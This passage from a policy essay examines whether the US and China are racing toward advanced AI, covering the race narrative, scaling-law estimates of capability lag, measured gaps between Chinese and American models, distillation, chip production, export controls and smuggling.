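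In 2025 the industry wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The head of a technology trade group called this moratorium "important in the race against China", according to Arbel and Tokson. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's action plan and cited it to support every policy it proposed, from faster data center construction to looser copyright rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the arms-race story a "critical asset" for American AI companies because it wins them government support.

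Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the race. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter export controls so that China cannot build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to those developers, calls the controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each company's account of how to win suits its own business. But since they disagree about policy, the whole industry cannot have invented the race claim simply to get one policy.

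### How officials use it

Officials in the Biden administration came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and that the first country to build it could gain a lasting advantage. According to Triolo, their concern shifted between 2021 and 2022 from the misuse of advanced AI by anyone to the unspecified advantages China might gain if it reached AGI first. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, stressed the importance of advanced computing in a speech in the autumn of 2022. That October the administration introduced its first sweeping chip controls.

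The most quoted evidence of this thinking comes from Axios in January 2025, when two of its reporters wrote that Biden's senior officials said privately that every move was "calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI ...", and that nothing else mattered. Amadori and colleagues attribute the passage to Sullivan, but it is the reporters' summary of conversations with several officials. The passage is good evidence that fear of China dominated the administration's private discussions of AI, but it does not show what Sullivan himself said, or that the officials had evidence of a Chinese push for AGI.

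The Trump administration still describes AI development as a race, but it has changed what counts as winning. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks defined winning as having the world run on American technology. Rendall and colleagues note that the administration has repeatedly loosened controls on advanced chips, including the H200. Officials would have a strong reason not to sell China these chips if they believed it was close to a permanent and ruinous lead in AGI.

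The race claim also helps American politicians argue against restricting AI development at home. Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Senator Ted Cruz has argued that America should beat China through innovation, not by burdening developers with European-style rules. Neither claim depends on what the Chinese government is trying to do, since a politician could say that American rules would help China get ahead even if China wanted only better factories.

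### The missile gap

Critics of the race claim have a precedent in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. Senators, journalists and Air Force officers warned of this after the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. Some American intelligence estimates allowed for as many as 500 Soviet missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. In September 1961, drawing on satellite photographs, American intelligence put the number of Soviet launchers at between 10 and 25, fewer than the United States had.

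During the Cold War, the US Air Force gave some of the highest estimates of Soviet strength and stood to receive many of the new American missiles. Politicians also had little to lose by overestimating the Soviets, since voters were more likely to punish them for being unprepared. Rendall and colleagues compare today's AI companies to earlier groups that exaggerated foreign threats, had information that outsiders lacked and stood to gain from competition.

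But the comparison with the missile gap fails in two ways. Everyone agreed that the Soviet Union wanted long-range missiles, and the mistake was about how many it had. With AI, people disagree about whether the Chinese government wants AGI at all, which satellite photos can't show. Kennedy also said America was falling behind, while Trump says it is leading China and must stay ahead, so showing that America is ahead wouldn't refute him.

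Missiles were also easier to count than AI capabilities. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting" and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. Outsiders can test the models that Chinese companies release, which gives them better information than anyone had about Soviet missiles in 1958, but they cannot test models that labs keep secret. And in the 1950s the US government decided how many missiles to buy, whereas American AI companies compete with one another for customers and would probably go on spending heavily even if Washington stopped talking about China.

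The build-up continued after the missile gap proved to be a false alarm. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles during the 1960s, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The false alarm helped to justify a larger American force, which Soviet planners then had to take into account, but the Soviet leadership also had other reasons to build missiles, including its retreat in the Cuban missile crisis.

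### Self-serving, true and self-fulfilling

The race claim could be both profitable and correct, just as smoke alarm companies profit from a justified fear of fire. Transformer accepts that some of the people who make the claim sincerely believe it. Their interests are a reason to ask for independent evidence, but not to assume that they are wrong.

The same caution applies to people who deny there is a race. Anyone who wants to slow AI development benefits if China is not racing, because fear of China is a common objection to slowing down. Amadori and colleagues, for instance, want urgent international agreements to limit the risks of AI. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. But the foundation has funded people on both sides of the argument, since under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it also supported research groups that helped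 shape Biden's chip controls.

A false belief that China is racing can also come true because people act on it. Arbel and Tokson call such a belief a "hyperstition." If American officials spend more because they think China is racing, Chinese officials may see the spending as a threat and start racing too. Rendall and colleagues think this could happen even though China does not yet seem to be racing. *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, accepts that America would probably win such a race, since winning is easy when only one side is racing. It then asks what America would do with a lead of a year or two while China caught up.

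There is some evidence that American policy is already affecting Chinese thinking. The White House published its AI action plan in July 2025, during an international AI conference in Shanghai. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. In his memo a year later, Tang pointed to foreign companies planning clusters of one or two million chips and suggested that the companies probably wanted models to train themselves.

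None of this proves that American talk of a race caused Zhipu's plan. Tang writes that Zhipu has worked on large models for nearly a decade, and its founders might have wanted AGI whatever Washington did. But a Chinese official who now asks for more money for frontier AI can cite American budgets, export controls and speeches as evidence that the United States is racing. If Beijing grants the request, Americans who warned that China was racing will appear to have been right, even if it wasn't racing when they first said so.

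## Does more money buy a lead in AI capability?

The third premise in the case for racing is that money buys a lead. The United States spends several times as much on AI as China and has the best models, but by most measurements Chinese developers match them within four to eight months. Spending more does improve capability, but each further gain costs more than the last, and much of what the leader learns also helps its rivals.

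### From money to compute to capability

AI developers use compute mainly to run experiments that show which methods work, to train a model with the best methods in one large run, and to run the finished model for customers. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), American export controls have slowed China, but they affect the country's AI ecosystem as a whole more than any single training run. A company with few chips can still put most of them into one good model, though it will have fewer left for experiments and customers.

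More compute improves a model in a fairly predictable way. During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and its error measures how far off the predictions are. Under what researchers call a *scaling law*, the error falls as a power of compute:

error = *k* × *C*^(−*b*)

Here *C* is the training compute, and *k* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. In a 2020 OpenAI paper, Jared Kaplan and colleagues put *b* at about 0.05 for language models. With that value, ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11 percent, and each further 11 percent cut takes another tenfold increase. If the first improvement costs a developer $100 million, the second will cost about $1 billion and the third about $10 billion, unless compute gets cheaper or the developer's methods improve.

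A small drop in error can still matter a lot, because it may let a model solve problems it used to get wrong. Test scores are therefore a better guide to what the money buys. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index and estimates how much compute some developers used for training. By its estimates, Elon Musk's company xAI used about 100 times as much training compute for Grok 3 as DeepSeek used for V3. On the index, Grok 3 scored 138.7 and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 136.5, a difference that could be measurement error.

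Companies also differ in how well they use their compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 and xAI's Grok 4 scored 147, although OpenAI seems to have used only about an eighth as much training compute. Epoch AI labels both compute estimates speculative. xAI would probably have built weaker models with less compute, but these comparisons show that a company can greatly outspend a competitor without getting a better model.

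### Why the same capability gets cheaper

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of capability with less compute, through better model designs, training data and training methods. Researchers call this *algorithmic progress*. It lets a follower match last year's best models for a fraction of what the leader paid to build them.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so efficiency improves almost threefold a year. Their range was five to fourteen months, which means a yearly improvement between fivefold and less than twofold.

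Epoch AI's data allow a rough check. OpenAI used about 21 trillion trillion calculations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Two years later, DeepSeek released an updated V3 that scored 11 points higher and was trained with about a sixth as many calculations. This implies that the computation needed to train a model of a given capability fell about 2.5-fold a year. The true rate should be higher, because DeepSeek's model was also better than GPT-4.

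Comparing other pairs of models gives very different rates of efficiency improvement. In July 2025 Alibaba released a Qwen3 model that outscored Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released five months earlier, and used about a seventh as much training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve a hundredfold in a year. But a single pair is weak evidence about the whole field, because Alibaba may simply have used its compute better than Anthropic, or learned from American models.

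### How far behind should a follower be?

A simple model combines these two effects. Suppose the leader has *R* times as much compute as the follower. Each year both sides multiply their compute by *g*, and both get *a* times as much out of each unit of it. Their effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by efficiency, therefore grows by a factor of *a* × *g* every year. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown *R*-fold. If that takes *t* years, then

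(*a* × *g*)^*t* = *R*, so *t* = ln *R* / ln(*a* × *g*),

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose *R* = 7, *a* = 3 and *g* = 2.5. Effective compute then grows 7.5-fold a year, and the follower is 0.97 years behind, or a little under 12 months. If the leader doubles its compute and the follower does not respond, *R* becomes 14 and the lag grows by about four months, to 1.31 years.

The result depends on how fast efficiency improves. The table keeps *g* at 2.5 and varies *a*.

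| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Lag when *R* = 7 | Lag when *R* = 14 | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 14.5 months | 19.7 months | 5.2 months |
| 3-fold | 11.6 months | 15.7 months | 4.1 months |
| 6-fold | 8.6 months | 11.7 months | 3.1 months |

A long lead is extremely expensive. With threefold efficiency gains, the leader needs 7.5 times the follower's compute to stay one year ahead, 56 times for two years and more than 400 times for three. It has to maintain that ratio every year, because the lead shrinks if the follower's compute starts to grow faster.

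The model leaves out several things that could make the lag longer. In the model, both sides discover better methods at the same time, but a leader can keep its methods secret. Finding those methods also takes compute for experiments, so the richer side may improve its efficiency faster. If AI systems took over much of this research, the leader's advantage could grow each year instead of staying constant.

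The model also leaves out factors that could shorten the lag. A follower with few customers can use a larger share of its chips for training, and it can copy some of the leader's work directly. Differences in people and data are also left out.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Several organisations have measured the *capability lag*, the time one country's best models take to match what another's could already do. The main government tester in the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro with nine sets of tests in five fields, including software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a later model from Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai.

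CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers, then looks for the date when American models had the same ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has made a similar comparison for cybersecurity, and so has Barry, a researcher at Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Estimate by | What it compares | Lag |
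|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity only | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity only | 6 to 7 months |

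CSIS, a Washington think tank, has also put the lag at about half a year. The estimates for open-weight models are relevant because most of China's leading models are open.

Most of these lags are shorter than the 12 months in the illustration. At the same growth rates, a seven-month lag would mean the leader had only about three times the follower's compute. Either American developers have a smaller advantage in training frontier models than in the illustration, or Chinese developers benefit from something that isn't in the formula.

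A lead of a few months can still mean a big difference in ability. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task that DeepSeek's model had. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times out of ten.

Developers' own results usually make the lag look shorter. V4 Pro was about two months behind by DeepSeek's figures and eight months behind by CAISI's. CAISI belongs to a government that wants to show America is ahead, but it chose its tests before seeing the results. Two of the tests were not public, so developers could not easily have trained their models on the answers. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

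The same disagreement arose over Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) reported that some experts had put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022. Chow wrote that new models from Moonshot and Alibaba seemed to have cut the lead from months to weeks. The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

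*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests Moonshot published, and Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. Independent testers at Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third, behind Fable 5 and an OpenAI model.

Kimi K3 may well have been weeks behind in some fields, but it was much further behind in cybersecurity. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 out of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, it never managed to run its own code on a target, which the best American models did in about 20 of 41 tasks.

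By late November some commentators expected the lag to grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, warned that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, still-maturing Chinese chip technology and a crackdown on distillation. This warning is about the future, so it does not contradict the shorter lags others had already measured.

### Why the gap can shrink in points but not in months

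Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, measures the gap in test scores instead of months. It found an average gap of 10 to 15 percent over the year before June 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The gap was 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. By October it was about 3 percent, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). China Daily, which is state-run, also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University as saying China is now only two to three months behind.

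How many months a score gap represents depends on how fast the best scores are rising. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Models without this ability have improved by 6 points a year. A 7-point gap is therefore six months of progress at the faster rate and 14 months at the slower one.

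The frontier may have moved even faster in 2026. The best open-weight models were 8 points behind closed ones on average, and Epoch AI measured a lag of four months, which suggests that closed models were improving at about 24 points a year rather than 14.

If the frontier slows down, the score gap can be small even when the follower is many months behind. Suppose the leader's best model scores 90 in January and 92 in December, when the follower reaches 90. The follower is only 2 points behind but took 11 months to match the leader's January score. A small score gap can therefore mean that the leader has slowed down, or that the tests have become too easy to show its progress.

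CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview show how much the choice of tests matters. The table gives the average score in each field, in percent.

| Field | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (3 tests) | 97.3 | 97.4 |
| Science (2 tests) | 83.0 | 88.0 |
| Software (2 tests) | 58.5 | 84.9 |
| Cybersecurity (2 tests) | 30.4 | 61.4 |

GLM-5.2's average score is 16 percent lower across all nine tests, but 2 percent lower on the mathematics and science tests alone. Both models get nearly everything right on the mathematics tests, so those tests cannot distinguish them. A 3 percent gap is therefore compatible with a lag of several months, especially in harder tasks such as writing software.

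Score gaps also change suddenly when a developer releases a model. Bloomberg Intelligence's two record-low gaps followed the releases of GLM-5.2 in June and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in September. A new American model could have widened the gap again within days.

Unreleased models make both kinds of gap harder to measure. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in June, and a Chinese company matches it in September. The public lag is three months, but the American company reached that level eight months earlier. The public score gap is also too small until the American model is released. Chinese companies can hold models back too, in which case the true lag is shorter than it looks.

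In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and released it only to selected organisations. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in an Anthropic report, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, that models with similar abilities had arrived. They found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete cyberattacks on its own. In the meantime, the organisations with access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, so the short lead was useful to them.

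The House Homeland Security Committee cites GLM-5.3 as a reason to stop assuming that Chinese models are safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. But a five-month gap is only slightly smaller, and Barry still estimates that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind. The bigger change is that anyone can now download a model with these abilities.

### How a lead leaks

Rivals can learn from the leader in at least four ways, most of them legal.

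**Published research.** A company that publishes a better method saves its competitors the cost of finding it. Chinese developers publish many of their methods. DeepSeek developed a form of attention, the process by which a model relates the parts of a text to one another, that needs less computation, and Zhipu then adopted it, according to Chan. American companies have become less willing to share their most advanced research as the cost of computing has grown. This may protect their lead, but it also means they learn less from one another.

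Anyone can download an open-weight model, study it and adapt it without paying for the original training. Good models are now coming from companies with little history in AI. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, gives the example of LongCat 2.0, which the food-delivery company Meituan released in June 2026. By the end of the month, it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Usage also depends on price, so LongCat was not necessarily among the three most capable.

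Gul argues that dozens of Chinese companies can now build competitive models, so China would stay close to the frontier even if one or two of them failed. To stay ahead of China, an American company has to outperform all of these companies.

**Staff moves and theft.** People who change jobs take what they know with them, including which experiments failed. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China recruits people with specialised knowledge through its Thousand Talents programme and similar schemes. Lohn also warned about theft from American AI developers, many of which are young companies with little experience of sophisticated espionage.

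In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is cheaper than discovering good answers through trial and error. The developer still needs a capable model to train and enough compute to train it.

CNAS (2026) explains that distillation gets around the main protection for a closed model because it doesn't require stealing the model's weights. American companies have spent heavily on guarding those weights, but they have to show customers the model's answers. Once one Chinese developer has copied an ability, others can distill it from that developer's model, so American companies would struggle to stop it spreading even if they blocked every suspicious account.

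The leader funds most of the research that leaks to its rivals. A company that spends more to find better methods also speeds up its followers, so part of the money does nothing for its lead. These spillovers are the main reason to doubt the fourth premise, that the rival cannot cheaply follow.

### DeepSeek as a test of cheap catching up

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a company that caught up at low cost. It released R1, its first major reasoning model, in January 2025, four months after OpenAI introduced the first models of this kind. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scored 139, ahead of OpenAI's o1-mini from September (137) but behind the full o1 model from December (143). R1 also scored more than 13 points higher than GPT-4, though Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used less than a fifth of the training compute OpenAI used for GPT-4.

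DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for V3, the base model for R1, at about $5.6 million. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, so it greatly understates what it would cost a new company to do the same. DeepSeek also knew that OpenAI had made reasoning models work, so it did not have to risk money finding out whether the approach was worth trying.

DeepSeek's R1 showed in 2025 that a company could get close to the frontier with far less compute than the leaders, but not that it could take the lead. More than a year later, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier, although it was the best Chinese model CAISI had tested by then.

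V4 Pro was still good value. CAISI found it cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model of similar ability, on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. Customers who do not need the best model may prefer a cheaper one, so DeepSeek does not necessarily lose users by being a few months behind. In the 30 days to early October 2026, V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter.

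### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

Distillation by Chinese companies is well documented. Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of copying its models' answers on a large scale. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described similar campaigns that used networks of accounts to hide where the requests came from. All three companies compete with Chinese developers, but they report much the same methods.

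The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reviews dozens of Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026. Some of the researchers were trying to acquire the reasoning abilities of leading Western models. The papers show that the researchers took distillation seriously, but not how much it contributed to China's overall progress.

The House committees go further and attribute much of China's "apparent progress" to American models. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) announced the results of their joint investigation on November 20. The investigators obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Those companies can explain why they chose Chinese models, but they probably don't know how DeepSeek or Zhipu trained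 the models.

The committees also consulted American AI developers and received classified briefings, so they may have stronger evidence that they cannot publish. According to their foreword, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. This is good evidence of copying, but it does not show how capable the Chinese models would have been otherwise.

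The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* addresses this question indirectly. The best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones since early 2025. The institute, which advocates tougher action against China, thinks a repeated cycle of distillation and release explains this better than independent innovation does. It argues that without distillation, the American lead might be far longer than seven months.

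But the simple model also predicts a steady lag without distillation. If the leader's compute advantage stays the same and both sides improve at the same rate, the follower stays the same number of months behind. The length of the lag is more informative. The follower was almost 12 months behind in the illustration, while the measured average was seven. Distillation might explain some of that difference, but so might a smaller compute advantage, open research or good engineering in China.

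Chinese developers' own designs support Chan's view that distillation has limits. A developer cannot get a new, more efficient form of attention by copying another model's answers. Moonshot has also designed a model that can handle texts of up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) with much less compute and memory.

GLM-5.3's cybersecurity abilities are harder to explain. Zhipu would have found it difficult to distill Mythos Preview, since Anthropic gave only selected organisations access. But limiting access to one model gives little protection when a competitor sells a similar one, and Zhipu could have learned from other American models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on one of CAISI's two cybersecurity tests, and a version with extra safeguards was publicly available.

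Chan's view fits the public evidence better than the committees' does. Distillation has probably helped Chinese developers catch up sooner, but they also needed their own research, engineers and compute to build models this good. The committees had some reason to use the word "apparent" in their claim, because V4 Pro did much better on the tests DeepSeek chose than on CAISI's. But a developer can get that result by choosing favourable tests, without copying anyone.

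The crackdown on distillation may provide better evidence. American companies now share information about suspicious accounts. If they stop most of the copying and the lag grows from seven months to nine, distillation may have been shortening the lag by about two months. The cause would be hard to identify if export controls and Chinese chips changed at the same time. In the illustration, a leader would need about 40 percent more compute to gain those two months, so stopping distillation could be much cheaper than building more data centers.

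## What can money not buy quickly?

Chip factories and power lines take years to build, and experienced researchers take years to train. A bigger budget shortens that time only a little. China's main shortage is advanced chips, while the main shortage in the United States is electricity. Both countries compete for the same researchers.

### Why China cannot buy its way level in chips

Chipmakers print circuits on a silicon wafer by shining light through a patterned mask, a step called *lithography*. Finer circuits need light with a shorter wavelength. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the previous generation. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has never let it deliver one to China.

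SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, therefore uses the older machines. It splits a fine pattern into several coarser ones and prints them one after another, slightly offset. Each extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment, which lowers the *yield*, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If a chip has ten critical layers and 99 percent of chips survive each pass, 90 percent of the chips work with one pass per layer, but only 67 percent work with four.

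This method has taken SMIC and Huawei as far as what the industry calls the 7-nanometre process. Rhodium Group reports that SMIC can't go smaller without losing a lot of yield, while TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, is moving most of its advanced production to 2 nanometres and below. TSMC's capacity at processes finer than 7 nanometres is more than 11 times Huawei and SMIC's capacity at 7. China is also developing its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype, but it had not yet made working chips and might not do so until 2030.

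**How many chips can Huawei make?** Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. For 2027, Rhodium Group's estimates for Huawei's entire Ascend line range from 1.2 million to more than 6 million. The low estimate assumes that yields are poor and AI chips get a quarter of China's 7-nanometre capacity, which Huawei also needs for its phones. The high estimate assumes that half the chips work and AI chips get half the capacity. For comparison, Nvidia shipped 6 million Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025.

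Chip counts make Huawei look closer to Nvidia than it is, because each Huawei chip does less. According to testimony published in June 2026 by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei makes 4 million chips in 2027 and still finds that they would supply only about 2 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's output that year. Both sources favour export controls, but their figures are consistent with each other. At a seventeenth of the power, 4 million Huawei chips equal about 235,000 of Nvidia's best, which is 2 percent of roughly 12 million.

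Chinese companies held 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025. That share also rises when foreign suppliers sell less, so it doesn't show that China has enough chips.

Memory may hold Huawei back more than SMIC does. An AI chip needs *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea make about 85 percent of the world's supply, and the American company Micron makes the rest. The United States bans sales of this memory to China, so Huawei depends on a limited stockpile until a Chinese company can supply it. The leading candidate, CXMT, was aiming to mass-produce one type in 2026, but Rhodium Group calls its ability to deliver unproven.

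Huawei makes up for slower chips by wiring many of them together. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips, while the competing Nvidia system joins 72. This works, but it takes 2.5 times as much electricity to do the same amount of computing, and it uses more of the chips that China is short of.

Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented. It predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, and will use Chinese ones at extra cost when they have to.

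### American export controls since 2022

The United States has both tightened and loosened its rules on chip sales to China since October 2022.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington requires a license to ship advanced AI chips to China and presumes that it will refuse |
| October 2023 | It tightens the rules and widens their scope |
| April 2025 | It requires a license for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules |
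| July 2025 | It lifts the H20 restriction, and China then restricts H20 imports itself |
| December 2025 | President Trump allows sales of the stronger H200 to approved Chinese buyers, with 25 percent of the revenue going to the government |
| November 2026 | Washington requires a license for chips bound for data centers abroad that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies |

The H200 decision led to many licenses. Companies asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and that the records mark them "Approved,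 not shipped".

Nobody outside the companies and governments involved seems to know how many H200s arrived in China. The Chinese government was an obstacle as well as the American one. Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March 2026, when it reportedly paused production to wait for Beijing to approve imports, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It used the spare capacity for American orders, then said in mid-March that it would start making H200s for China again. American customers were already waiting for chips, so a chip made for China can delay one for an American data center.

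The November 2026 rule covers renting chips. Until then, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could legally rent the same chip in, say, Malaysia and use it over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wants to stop companies from getting around the limits on shipments in this way.

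Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, explains that an exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is an official measure of chip speed, and the threshold equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips at their published speed, far fewer than a developer needs to train a frontier model. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. Exporters also need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

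The rule covers exporting chips but not renting them, a gap criticized in the opinion article *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for a bill that would let the Commerce Department license remote access to chips, but the Senate has not passed it. In *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) add that Chinese companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

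### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most careful public estimate of smuggling. It estimates that computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That is about a third of China's total and roughly what Elon Musk's xAI had at the time. The 90 percent confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing outside China, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It then used the number of dealers inside China and the size of their orders to estimate how many smuggled chips they were selling. The first method gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000.

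Two cases make up most of the first count. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations. The largest unknown is how much smuggling investigators miss. Epoch AI assumes they catch between 10 and 80 percent, and the evidence can't narrow that range much.

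Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. Nanos and colleagues found that China records importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. Part of the gap is innocent, because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it ships them, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. Many servers also contain no restricted chips. But the average server arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests AI hardware.

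Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that enough restricted Nvidia chips have reached China to use more than 1.5 gigawatts. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, so that would be enough power for a million of them, which is within Epoch AI's range. SemiAnalysis sells data on the chip industry, and much of the evidence for its estimate is private.

Renting computing power remotely may soon matter more than smuggling chips. Remote access supplies a quarter of China's AI computing power, according to Institute for Progress research cited in the opinion article. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put this rented capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, with a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The new rule came three weeks after that forecast and could make it far too high.

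### Two scenarios for the compute gap

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2, 2026) compared two policies to examine how much difference the controls can make. It measures the gap as the computing power installed in the United States divided by all the computing power available to Chinese companies, including what they rent.

In the transactional scenario, Trump makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent computing power from the big American cloud companies. In the enforcement scenario, the US government stops smuggling and remote access and revokes the H200 licenses. Each scenario has two endings, depending on how fast China expands its own chip production.

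| Scenario | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times, up from 6 | 17 times | 5 times |

In the transactional scenario, the gap falls even if China's factories produce less than expected, because Chinese companies can rent chips they can't make. Fast growth in Chinese production explains the further fall from 5 to 3. Under strict enforcement, the loss of rented, smuggled and licensed chips doubles the gap in 2027. After that, China depends almost entirely on its own factories, so the gap in 2030 varies much more.

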